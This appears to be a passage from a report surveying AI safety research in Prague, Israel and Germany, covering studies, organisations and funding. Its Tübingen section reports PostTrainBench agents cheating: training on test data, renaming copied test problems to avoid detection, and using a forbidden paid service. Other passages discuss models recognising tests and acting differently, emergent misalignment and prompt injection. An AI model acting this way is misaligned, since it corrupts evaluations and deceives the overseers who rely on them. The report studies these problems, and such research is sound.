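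GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 each wrote descriptions and judged those written by all five models. The prompts resembled ordinary requests to an assistant, such as recommending one product or choosing a paper for a literature review. Each pair of descriptions appeared twice, in opposite orders, because some models tend to favour whichever comes first.

A preference for the model's text could simply mean the text was better, so Laurito and colleagues also asked 13 research assistants to choose, without telling them who had written what. They counted a preference as bias only where the models chose the model's text more often than the assistants did. The table shows how often each group chose it.

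| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap between people and the models was widest for products. People usually preferred the seller's own description, while the models chose GPT-4's version nearly nine times out of ten. For papers and films, people also preferred GPT-4's text, but the models chose it somewhat more often. There was no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

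The human comparison is the weakest part of the study because only six research assistants judged each kind of item, and their taste may not match that of real shoppers or scientists. The film test also isolates style less well, since a summary written from memory may include different events from the Wikipedia summary. All five models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to the models people use today.

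In a published letter, Yu and colleagues questioned the study's datasets and human judges, and its use of the word "identity" for what might be a reaction to style. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists take great care over abstracts, so the human texts were not easy to beat. They agreed that larger and more varied groups of people should repeat the comparison. They also accepted that the models may be reacting to style rather than to the author's identity, though a seller who writes in a human style would lose customers in either case.

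A later re-analysis confirmed the main result and narrowed its meaning. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reproduced all the published figures from 21,828 valid choices in the public data. He then tested whether each model preferred its own writing to other models'. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test would almost certainly have detected a five-point advantage, but it could not rule out one of two or three points.

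The models therefore seem to have similar preferences, rather than simply recognising and favouring their own writing. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. A seller could appeal to all five with one description, but the choice of model to write it would matter, since they only slightly preferred descriptions by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral to human ones.

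Żatuchin also found that the order of the texts decided the choice for about 40% of the items in a typical run. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this pushed the results towards 50% and probably hid part of the preference. Llama, for example, chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time among items where the order made no difference.

If companies use such models to sort job applications or offers from suppliers, people may have to pay for a good AI writing assistant to be considered fairly. Laurito and colleagues call this a "gate tax". They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents run businesses and gradually trade mostly with one another. The experiment supports the first concern better, because it tested single choices and not a market. It is still useful evidence for *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the models favoured machine-written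 text without being designed to.

### Game theory and responsible AI

Prague's universities were strong in game theory before ACS existed. Researchers from Charles University and the Czech Technical University worked with a team in Edmonton on DeepStack, a program that beat professional poker players in 2016. Poker players hide information from their opponents, and a model that detects a test may similarly hide information from its testers.

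Vojtěch Kovařík, a Czech game theorist who has also worked with Vincent Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon, studies how to test AI models that may recognise a test. In a 2025 position paper, he and his co-authors argued that testers should allow for such models behaving strategically. A model may behave well only because it recognises the test, so good behaviour is informative only if the model cannot tell the test from real use or has no reason to act differently. Game theory can help testers work out when these conditions hold.

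Kovařík has discussed the paper with Responsible AI in Prague, a group at the Czech Technical University. Its core members are computer scientists who mostly work on explaining AI systems' decisions. According to the AI Center CTU, they are developing a framework for judging such explanations in light of EU regulation, with help from philosophers at a Prague centre for technology ethics. The group also holds weekly meetings and gives public talks on subjects such as unfair automated decisions. This is safety research in the broad sense, and McAleese's list does not include it.

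### Hiring in three cities

ACS has depended on larger hubs from the start. Kulveit worked in Oxford before he founded it, Californian instructors helped build the local community, and most of the researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* worked elsewhere. In October 2025 the group offered new staff a choice of Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) advertised contracts of one to two years at $80,000 to $300,000 a year. The top of that range is well above the £145,000 limit for most staff at Britain's AI Security Institute.

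The group was looking for three kinds of researcher. One would study gradual disempowerment, using economics, history or the theory of interactions among many agents. Another would run experiments on the "psychology" of language models, including how they describe themselves and how ideologies spread between them. The third, a machine learning specialist, would turn such ideas into rigorous tests.

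The first reason Kulveit gave for joining was the importance of the questions. Staff would also have flexible work, a wide network of collaborators and the freedom to state their views in public. They would publish some conventional academic papers, which would help if they later wanted a university job.

He was equally open about the drawbacks. New staff should not expect regular hours, a nice office or a manager who tells them what to do. They would travel a lot, mostly to conferences and research retreats. Some of the subjects are psychologically hard to work on, and researchers may wait a long time to learn whether they are on the right track.

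It is unclear how many of the posts ACS filled, or which city the new staff live in. Three more researchers in Prague would increase the Czech total on McAleese's list by 30%, while three more in London would increase Britain's by about 2%.

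## Israel

AI safety work in Israel falls into four kinds, mostly with different employers, funders and audiences. A small nonprofit called ALTER works on policy and technical standards. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads CORAL, a group that studies the theory of learning agents. Two companies with large venture capital funding test or build AI models. Several university groups do interpretability research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only CORAL in Israel, with two full-time equivalents, so its figure for the country omits most of this work.

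### ALTER and the attempt to build a community

David Manheim, a policy researcher, leads the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). In 2022 ALTER organised the AI Safety Israel Conference with the University of Haifa and the Technion, a technical university also in Haifa. ALTER aimed the event mainly at people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable, so the talks were meant to introduce the field rather than present new results. Stuart Russell of Berkeley was the best-known speaker, and Israeli academics with related research also spoke.

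By 2023 Israel had an AI safety reading group and a regular coworking day at the local effective altruism office. The war that began that October put the coworking day on hold. It also nearly stopped ALTER's work on infectious disease policy, because the government had little attention for anything else. At the end of 2024 members were still discussing whether to restart the coworking days. In mid-2026 the war was again delaying ALTER's work, this time on Israeli rules for dangerous biological research.

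Money was the other problem. ALTER had received a grant connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX went bankrupt in 2022 it returned the roughly two thirds it had not spent or committed. In late 2024 it received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One grantmaker commented that Israel was not a priority country, and another that organisations with several aims are hard to evaluate. ALTER also campaigns for iodised table salt in Israel, which it values partly because the campaign gives it access to members of parliament. ALTER answered that nearly all its policy work is international and that only its support for new researchers is mainly domestic. This is fair, but supporting new researchers is also the work that could turn Israel into a hub, and ALTER had too little money to fund promising researchers there directly.

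ALTER's position has since improved. In 2025 Open Philanthropy and two other grantmakers paid for a year of AI policy work, and by mid-2026 ALTER had tentative funding until the end of 2028. The 2025 grants covered only AI policy, so they did not pay for a larger Israeli research community.

Much of the policy work takes place in committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Manheim is a co-author of a standard on human oversight of AI systems that was nearly final in mid-2026. ISO standards are voluntary, but laws often require companies to follow "best practice", and courts and regulators may use a standard to decide what this means. ALTER expects standards to define terms in the European Union's AI Act, such as "human oversight".

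Manheim and Aidan Homewood of the Centre for the Governance of AI have argued that putting a person in charge of a system does not by itself provide oversight or control. An employee who has to approve hundreds of automated decisions an hour, for example, can stop any of them but has no time to judge them. They also argue that meaningful control and oversight are both impossible for some kinds of system. A standard that accepted a nominal human supervisor would hide this problem.

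The influence of such work is hard to judge. As evidence of its influence, ALTER reports that language models estimated a 40% probability that one of its papers directly or indirectly informed a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The paper had called for an independent board to set standards for AI audits. This is very weak evidence, because language models have no special information about where Hassabis got his ideas. The progress of the ISO standard is better evidence, although Manheim is only one of many contributors.

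ALTER has also set up an annual prize for AI safety research done in Israel, together with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence. Its advisers include the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The judges had chosen the first winner by mid-2026, and ALTER planned to announce the result at an Israeli AI conference. A prize is a cheap way to reach salaried academics without requiring them to join an organisation.

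### What CORAL tries to prove

Kosoy calls her programme the learning-theoretic agenda. She aims to prove mathematically that an AI system which learns about the world will act well on behalf of the people it serves. Such a proof usually sets a limit on regret, the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it could have received if it had known the right description of its surroundings from the start. If the regret per decision shrinks towards zero over time, the agent has learned what it needed to know.

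Most proofs of this kind assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a simple case where this assumption fails. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some known set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may lie outside it, and if Bob adopts such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. An AI system would often be in Alice's position, because its environment would contain people and other AI systems at least as complicated as its own model of them.

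A Bayesian agent can become very confident in one of its hypotheses even if all of them are wrong. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel to deal with this problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the action whose worst average result, across the distributions in the set, is best.

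Suppose an agent has to choose a courier every day. Courier A has a 60% chance of being on time. Courier B's chance may change unpredictably from day to day but always stays between 40% and 90%. An agent that treated every value in this range as equally likely would expect B to be on time 65% of the time and choose B. An infra-Bayesian agent would choose A, because A guarantees a 60% chance and B guarantees only 40%.

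Now suppose the agent also considers a second hypothesis, under which A is the same but B's rate stays between 70% and 90%. B would then have the better guarantee. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, and its regret over T days is

R = T × V* − expected number of deliveries on time

Here V* is the best guarantee under the true hypothesis, so it is 60% in the first case and 70% in the second. If the second hypothesis is true, an agent that always chooses A has a regret of 10 deliveries in every 100, so it should try B. If B is on time 80% of the time, the agent still can't tell which hypothesis is true, but it doesn't need to, because 80% is better than either guarantee. If B's average falls clearly below 70%, the agent can reject the second hypothesis and return to A. The agent only has to do about as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis but could not foresee B's behaviour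 within it.

### Changing one's mind consistently

Statisticians and economists used sets of probabilities long before infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel added, among other things, a rule for updating these sets that does not make an agent abandon a good plan for no reason. This problem can arise with an urn like the one the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The agent plans to bet on "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, rather than "red or yellow", which wins with a probability of at least 1/3.

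Somebody then draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. This gives the agent no reason to switch bets, because both would have paid the same for a yellow ball. But if the agent updates every distribution in its set and looks at the worst case again, it would switch to red. There might be no black balls, so the guarantee for black is now zero, while the guarantee for red is still 1/3.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by recording what each bet would have earned if the ball had been yellow. If the urn has y yellow balls, the bet on "black or yellow" gets (60 − y)/90 for black and keeps y/90 for yellow. The total is 2/3 whatever y is, so the agent sticks to its plan. In the formal theory, each member of the set consists of a scaled probability distribution and a number called the offset, which stores the value from possibilities that observation has ruled out.

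The theory also covers cases where somebody predicts the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees an open box with $1,000 and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, agents who take only the closed box get $900,000 on average, and those who take both get $101,000. An agent that treats the contents as fixed takes both anyway. Kosoy told the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism gives a fully formal solution to a very large class of such problems, which earlier decision theories had addressed only informally.

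Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent made the more profitable choice in Newcomb's problem. In another test, where the environment contained uncertainty that no probability could describe, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents. That test favours the agent, however, because both were designed around worst cases. The agent also handles only simple decisions with a limited number of outcomes, where one choice does not affect the situation it faces next. The work is still useful because it turns the theory into code that others can run and extend.

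### A fast algorithm for a narrow case

Kosoy had already shown that, for a large class of problems like the courier example, an agent can keep its regret growing only with the square root of the number of rounds. That proof put no limit on computing time, so the agent could be too slow to be useful. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with an efficient algorithm.

In this case the possible actions form a ball, in any number of dimensions, and so do the possible outcomes. The reward depends linearly on both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome of an action must satisfy. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that represents what it has learned about these equations. It chooses the action with the best guaranteed reward according to the ellipsoid, repeats that action for a while and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside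 the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Kosoy and Pathak prove that this rarely happens, and that when it doesn't, the learner's reward is already close to the true guarantee.

Kosoy and Pathak's first version of the algorithm repeated each action for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret over T rounds grew roughly as T^(2/3). A better version checks the results after every round and stops early if they stray too far. This reduces the growth to roughly √T, and no algorithm can do much better. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 1,000 instead of 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement after Kosoy and Pathak gave it their notes.

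Small changes to the problem make it intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no fast general method exists unless P = NP. The same happens if the actions form a shape with many flat faces. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best action is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

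The result falls far short of what a safe AI assistant would need. The learner knows the reward function in advance, so the theorem does not address how a system could find out what people want. The learner's actions also have no lasting effects, whereas many of the worst mistakes an AI system could make would be irreversible. Researchers who share Kosoy's view that alignment needs a better theory of learning can see the result as a necessary early step. It will matter less if developers can make systems safe by testing and correcting them, without a general theory.

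### How much of CORAL is in Israel

CORAL's main link to Israel is Kosoy, who is also at the Technion. At the end of 2024, ALTER described the team she managed as based in the United States. The group became a separate organisation in 2025 and has an address in Delaware. This is weak evidence of where its staff live, since many American organisations register there regardless of location. But no other member clearly works in Israel, so even the figure of two full-time equivalents may be too high.

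The funding also comes from abroad. CORAL has a contract under ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in Britain. The contract is with AshGro, an American nonprofit that manages money for research projects, and ALTER was a subcontractor so that it could employ Kosoy. In mid-2026, ALTER expected money from ARIA, Britain's AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy to last until about the end of 2027.

Interest in the theory is just as widely spread. ALTER once asked for the names of people interested in mathematical work on alignment and received well over 100 responses. The 15 people who built the infra-Bayesian agent worked through SPAR, a mentoring programme, under a mentor at the University of Chicago. Their institutions are in places as far apart as Buenos Aires and Stuttgart, and none of the 15 lists an Israeli affiliation.

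### Irregular and the security industry

Israel's largest safety employer is probably Irregular, which Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs. It had 25 staff in September 2025, most of them in Israel, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. That is more people than McAleese's list includes for Zurich, Prague and Israel combined, though some of the 25 may not be researchers.

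Irregular runs two kinds of tests. The first measures how much a model could help an attacker. Staff put the model in a simulated network and see whether it can get past antivirus software, map the systems it finds, or carry out an attack without human help. In the second, they attack the model itself to see how well it resists. A developer can use the first kind of test to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and the second to find out whether those safeguards work.

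A model's score depends heavily on how difficult the tasks are, so Irregular has published a scoring system called SOLVE, which rates how hard it is to find and exploit a particular software flaw. Without such a rating, a score of eight tasks out of ten does not show whether a model is a serious threat or only as good as a student.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government pay Irregular for this work. Kovacs, in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, also lists Google among the companies it works with and notes that Irregular has published several papers on Claude and ChatGPT. Irregular had millions of dollars in annual revenue by the time it announced its funding. Its income is steadier than ALTER's has ever been, but the company depends on the businesses whose models it tests. It has a commercial reason to be accurate, because a missed danger would embarrass its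 clients, but also a commercial reason to avoid publishing results they would dislike.

Irregular's clearest ties to Israel's cybersecurity industry are its investors. They include Assaf Rappaport, chief executive of the cloud security company Wiz, and Ofir Ehrlich, who runs the cloud company Eon, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m* (2025). The American venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint led the $80 million investment. The founders have worked mostly on AI. Lahav was a researcher at IBM, and Nevo led projects at Google Research, including one on detecting wildfires.

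Israel has many engineers who know how to break into computer systems, so this kind of testing is a natural speciality there. Check Point's purchase of Lakera suggests that established security firms also see a market in protecting AI. In Calcalist's *Mapping the leading Israeli talent shaping the next era of AI*, the investor Yonatan Mandelbaum names AI security and computer vision as the two areas where Israel is at the frontier, and calls AI safety "a cousin of AI security". His two examples of safety companies are Irregular and Attestable, a start-up expected to help AI agents check that the data they exchange are genuine. Mandelbaum's firm has reportedly invested in Attestable, so he has an interest in presenting the sector as promising.

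As with Lakera, though, security work mostly addresses human attackers. Customers are less likely to pay for protection against a model that hides its intentions from its developers.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever, who is Israeli, studied in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. SSI has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. It planned to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to develop its abilities and safety together without the pressure of regular releases.

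SSI had more than 50 staff in its two offices in late August 2026, according to Globes, but the number in Tel Aviv is unclear. The same article says SSI has raised $7 billion, most of it from the chip maker Nvidia. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, gives $8 billion. Either sum is thousands of times the $339,900 grant that ALTER received during the first months of the war, mostly for research on learning theory.

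SSI has published nothing that outsiders could use to judge its approach to safety. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that the company had released no research in its first two years and that its website had long contained only a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company's first model would come out by the end of August 2026. No release seems to have followed. Singh's October overview covers the company's aims and funding but mentions no model.

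Today's models normally keep the same parameters after training, but SSI's model would, according to rumours, adjust its parameters while it reads and so keep learning from each user. Some experts who spoke to Globes expect this to make it safer. Uri Eliabayev, an Israeli AI consultant, disagrees, because constant learning might change the model's behaviour in unexpected ways. His concern is reasonable, since developers would learn less from safety tests before release if the model kept changing afterwards.

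Former employees of SSI's Tel Aviv office have had some influence on the local industry. In February 2026 Globes reported that Shahar Papini, a senior engineer there, had left to co-found Attestable, which had raised nearly $20 million before it had a product. For now, SSI is better evidence of Israeli talent and investor enthusiasm than of safety research in Israel.

### Interpretability at the universities

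Israeli universities have published far more about how language models work than Israeli companies have. Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion and Mor Geva's at Tel Aviv University are among the best known. Many of their papers are about the internal structure of models and how models store facts, and the researchers often present this work as computational linguistics or machine learning. This helps explain why neither group appears under Israel in a list of safety organisations.

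In 2025 Zorik Gekhman, Belinkov and colleagues from the Technion and Google Research tested whether models contain more factual knowledge than their answers reveal. They collected many possible answers to each question, labeled each one correct or incorrect, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer received the higher score.

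They scored the answers in two ways. The external score used the probabilities the model gave to the words of an answer, which anyone using the model could in principle observe. The internal score came from a small classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations. On average across three open-weight models, the internal method ranked 40% more pairs of answers correctly than the external method, which is the relative difference between ranking 50% and 70% of pairs correctly.

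In some cases the internal score ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Asking a model the same question many times is a common way to find out what it can do, but this result shows that the method can miss knowledge the model has. A safety tester checking whether a model contains dangerous information faces the same difficulty.

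The experiment used fairly small models and short factual questions, and it did not suggest that the models were hiding answers deliberately. The classifier also needed examples with known answers, so the method would be harder to apply to questions that people cannot answer themselves. The experiment does support a main hope of interpretability research, that looking inside a model can reveal things its output does not.

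Geva studies where such knowledge is stored. In 2021 she and her colleagues showed that the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard language model, work rather like a memory. Part of each layer responds to particular patterns in the text, and another part makes certain next words more likely. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh, Geva and colleagues built on this kind of analysis with a method for removing a concept from a model. The method breaks the contents of these layers into simpler features, finds the ones related to the concept and deletes them from the parameters.

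In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this technique cut the models' accuracy on questions about the chosen concept to as little as 7.7%. It was only slightly more effective at erasing the concept than the best earlier methods, but it did less damage to related knowledge and was harder to reverse. Developers could use it to remove knowledge about weapons from a model before releasing it. Training a model to refuse is less secure, because the knowledge stays in the model and anyone who gets past the refusal can reach it.

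These groups work more closely with colleagues abroad and in industry than with the rest of Israel's safety field. Belinkov, for instance, worked with David Bau's group in Boston on its study of how language models track beliefs. ALTER's prize could make such research more visible as safety work, but it does not create jobs. Some Israelis who want to work on safety at a frontier lab go to American companies. Boaz Barak, for example, joined OpenAI and is now one of its more senior safety researchers.

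## Germany, Paris and Brussels

Germany publishes more AI safety articles than any country except the United States and China, but it has no clear entry on McAleese's list of technical safety organisations. It is slightly ahead of Britain in the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad count, though Britain has more of the highly cited articles. The Technical University of Munich accounts for at most 13% of the German total. France has less than half as many articles as Germany, but Paris has a specialist nonprofit. The office that enforces EU rules for the most capable AI models is in Brussels.

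### Why the lists leave Germany out

The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. Safe AI Germany (SAIGE), which tries to bring Germans into research on advanced AI, warned in a funding appeal that people usually take the word to mean industrial safety or data protection. Engineers might therefore mistake AI safety for dull compliance work.

Industrial safety has its own well-developed methods. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. A higher combined rating brings stricter rules for design and testing. The method works best when engineers can trace each requirement to the software that meets it. They can't do this for a neural network that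 recognises pedestrians, because that ability depends on millions of learned numbers. From 2019 to 2022, German carmakers, suppliers and research institutes studied how to show that such a network is safe enough for a car, in a publicly funded project called KI Absicherung.

Of the ten companies with the most articles in the count, only Bosch is neither American nor Chinese. Its articles average about 60 citations, more than twice the average for the Technical University of Munich.

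German researchers are also strong in explainability and robustness. A group in Berlin developed a widely used method for showing which parts of a picture led a classifier to its answer. In 2019 the group described a system that seemed good at recognising horses but relied partly on a copyright tag on many of the horse pictures. In Tübingen, Matthias Bethge and his colleagues found that standard image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape, so they tended to label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. These systems made the same sort of mistake as the game-playing program in David Krueger's coin experiment. But the German researchers mostly worked in computer vision departments, which lists of AI safety organisations don't cover.

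DFKI's *Centres of Excellence for AI Research* lists six national centres, whose lead institutions include universities in Berlin, Munich, Dresden and Tübingen. A professor at one of these publicly funded centres can study safety without founding a nonprofit or getting a grant from Open Philanthropy. Cavaglioni (2026), in *Germany’s AI ecosystem*, puts Munich slightly ahead of Berlin in AI research activity in 2025, by 277 to 260, with Frankfurt, Stuttgart and Mannheim some way behind. Germany has no frontier lab whose former staff might start safety organisations nearby, as OpenAI's did in the Bay Area.

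Some Germans who wanted to work full time on advanced AI have left the country. Marius Hobbhahn studied for his doctorate in Tübingen and then founded Apollo Research in London. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, studied in Freiburg. One of SAIGE's donors called the recent brain drain "massive", but nobody seems to have counted how many people have left.

### Tübingen

Tübingen, a university town south of Stuttgart, has Germany's clearest cluster of research on advanced AI. Its ELLIS Institute opened in 2023 with a pledge of up to €100 million from the Hector Foundation, a German charity outside the effective altruist network. Three of the institute's group leaders work on safety and also belong to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Jonas Geiping, who arrived in October 2023, studies the safety and security of machine learning. Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join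 the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* announced the other two, Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi, who started in autumn 2025. Abdelnabi came from Microsoft in Cambridge and studies the security of AI agents and how they cooperate.

Andriushchenko had worked on jailbreaks at EPFL in Lausanne. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists four doctoral students in his new group, which studies the alignment of AI agents and ways to evaluate them. He has close ties to the larger hubs. Open Philanthropy helped pay for his doctorate, he has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and he mentors in MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko* research stream. The British government also supports all three Tübingen groups, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*. Money from the larger hubs therefore reaches Germany, but in these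 cases it goes to academics who already have posts.

One of the group's projects, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), tests whether AI agents can do part of an AI researcher's job. Each agent started with a small base model, which had learned to continue text but not to be a useful assistant. The agent had to improve the model's score on a particular test, with ten hours on one powerful chip, web access and no starter code. It could choose its own data and training methods, but it could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four base models and seven tests gave 28 combinations.

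The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% before training, and their developers' finished versions scored 51.1%. Some of the improvement probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the base models reached 18.1% without training when the prompt included a few worked examples. The agents did best on narrow tasks. One trained a Google model to score 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other tasks.

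Some agents also cheated. Another language model checked the runs and flagged Opus 4.6 for using test data 12 times in 84 runs. In one case Opus copied test problems and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. An OpenAI agent noted that it must not use a paid service to create training data, then used it for that purpose about four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts to train its model. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are more likely to break the rules. Their results support this only weakly, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations.

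The performance figures are already out of date. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports a score of 36.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. An average over all four models might differ, but the gap has narrowed since March.

### Bonn

Florian Mai founded the mAI alignment lab at the University of Bonn on 1 January 2025, as a junior research group within Lucie Flek's lab. The group works on scalable oversight, aiming to teach AI systems to split a complex task into parts that people can check. Mai also started a reading group and an alignment course in Bonn, and he helped organise a conference in Leuven, Belgium, on large-scale AI risks.

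Mai and Leonard Dung have studied whether different alignment methods would fail in the same circumstances. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three would fail only one time in a thousand. If they share a weakness, all three could fail as often as one time in ten.

The group has run experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Customers could cause this by accident when companies let them train a model further. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways to prevent it during training. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, then tested it on general questions.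 Without protection, 4% to 26% of its answers were misaligned, depending on the subject of the training data.

Two methods worked best. In the first, the researchers added a pattern linked to malicious answers to the model's internal activations during training. Because the pattern already pushed the model towards such answers, training changed the parameters less in that direction. The researchers then removed the pattern. The method cut the rate of misaligned answers by 96.6% on average.

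The second method mixed ordinary, helpful examples into the training data, adding only 5% to its size. The researchers chose examples that an aligned model found much more natural than misaligned models did, using the score

score = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

L measures how unlikely an example's answer is under a model. L_al is the value for the aligned model, L_mis is the average for several misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops very low values of L_al from distorting the ranking. The researchers also removed refusals, which had filled many of the top places in the ranking and made the trained model's answers less coherent. This method cut misaligned answers by 94.3% on average.

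Kaczér and colleagues prefer the second method, even though it reduced misalignment slightly less, because the first can stop a model from learning what the customer wants. They tested this by using reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model school mathematics. Normal training raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the malicious pattern added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the pattern's strength. A simpler version of the second method, which mixed in ordinary examples without the special selection, did no harm. Most of the misalignment results come from single runs on models much smaller than commercial ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain. State and federal money paid for the research, which is another reason a search for the field's usual funders would probably miss it.

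### Saarbrücken

Saarbrücken's main contribution is in security. Abdelnabi earned her doctorate there, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. According to the Tübingen AI Center, one of her papers was the first to identify indirect prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. AgentDojo, the tool from Zurich, tests AI agents against this attack.

Mario Fritz, a professor at CISPA, coordinates ELSA, an EU-funded network for research on secure and safe AI. The European Commission has extended the network's work until the end of August 2026, according to CISPA's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025). CISPA's *15 research institutions and universities join “ELSA”* (2025) reports that 15 institutions joined the 26 existing members in September 2025, bringing the total to 41. McAleese's list has 67 active technical organisations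 worldwide, but ELSA also covers privacy and technical robustness, so many of its researchers may never work on the risks of very advanced AI.

### Organising the field in Germany

Germany had several local AI safety groups before Jessica Pu Wang started a national one, SAIGE, in January 2026 with her own money. Its first training programme, based on one in Saarland, paired newcomers with mentors for research projects. SAIGE received 69 applications from would-be mentors but had room for only 22. Nearly 300 people registered for its launch event, and it has helped to set up local groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg. But SAIGE was short of money. Wang was the only full-time member of staff for the first six months, and she had the minimum target for an online funding appeal cut from $50,000 to $5,000.

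SAIGE counts a job at an established safety organisation or a place on MATS as a success. Since most of these jobs and places are abroad, its programme could at first send more people out of Germany. But one supporter pointed out that many Germans interested in safety never join the field because they find other work where they already live. Training those people would still help the field, even if some of them moved to London.

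A government institute could create more jobs in Germany. KIRA, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, was lobbying for one by March 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025). *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Security Council approved the institute on 8 June 2026, more than two years after Germany had promised at a summit in Seoul to support such bodies. On 31 August the government announced that it would be in Berlin. Munich, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken had also wanted to host it, as Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* reports, and its long-term location is still undecided.

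For now the institute relies on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency covers other safety questions, according to Invest in Berlin. The Network Agency also helps enforce the EU's AI Act, so developers may hesitate to show the institute an unreleased model if a regulator could learn about the model's faults. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should share only general findings with the two agencies, without confidential details about particular developers.

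Pay may be a bigger obstacle, because bodies that depend on federal money normally can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues favour making the institute a state-owned company, like Germany's agency for high-risk innovation, which is legally exempt from this rule. The government has not decided on the institute's legal form. Proposals for its annual budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million, close to what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute.

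TÜV, a group of German companies that inspect cars, lifts and factory equipment, wants chatbots to pass a compulsory independent test before release, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). TÜV has a commercial interest in such a rule, but it has long experience of testing products for hidden faults. Language models would be harder to certify than lifts, because they have many more uses and testers have no agreed list of the ways the models can fail.

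### Paris

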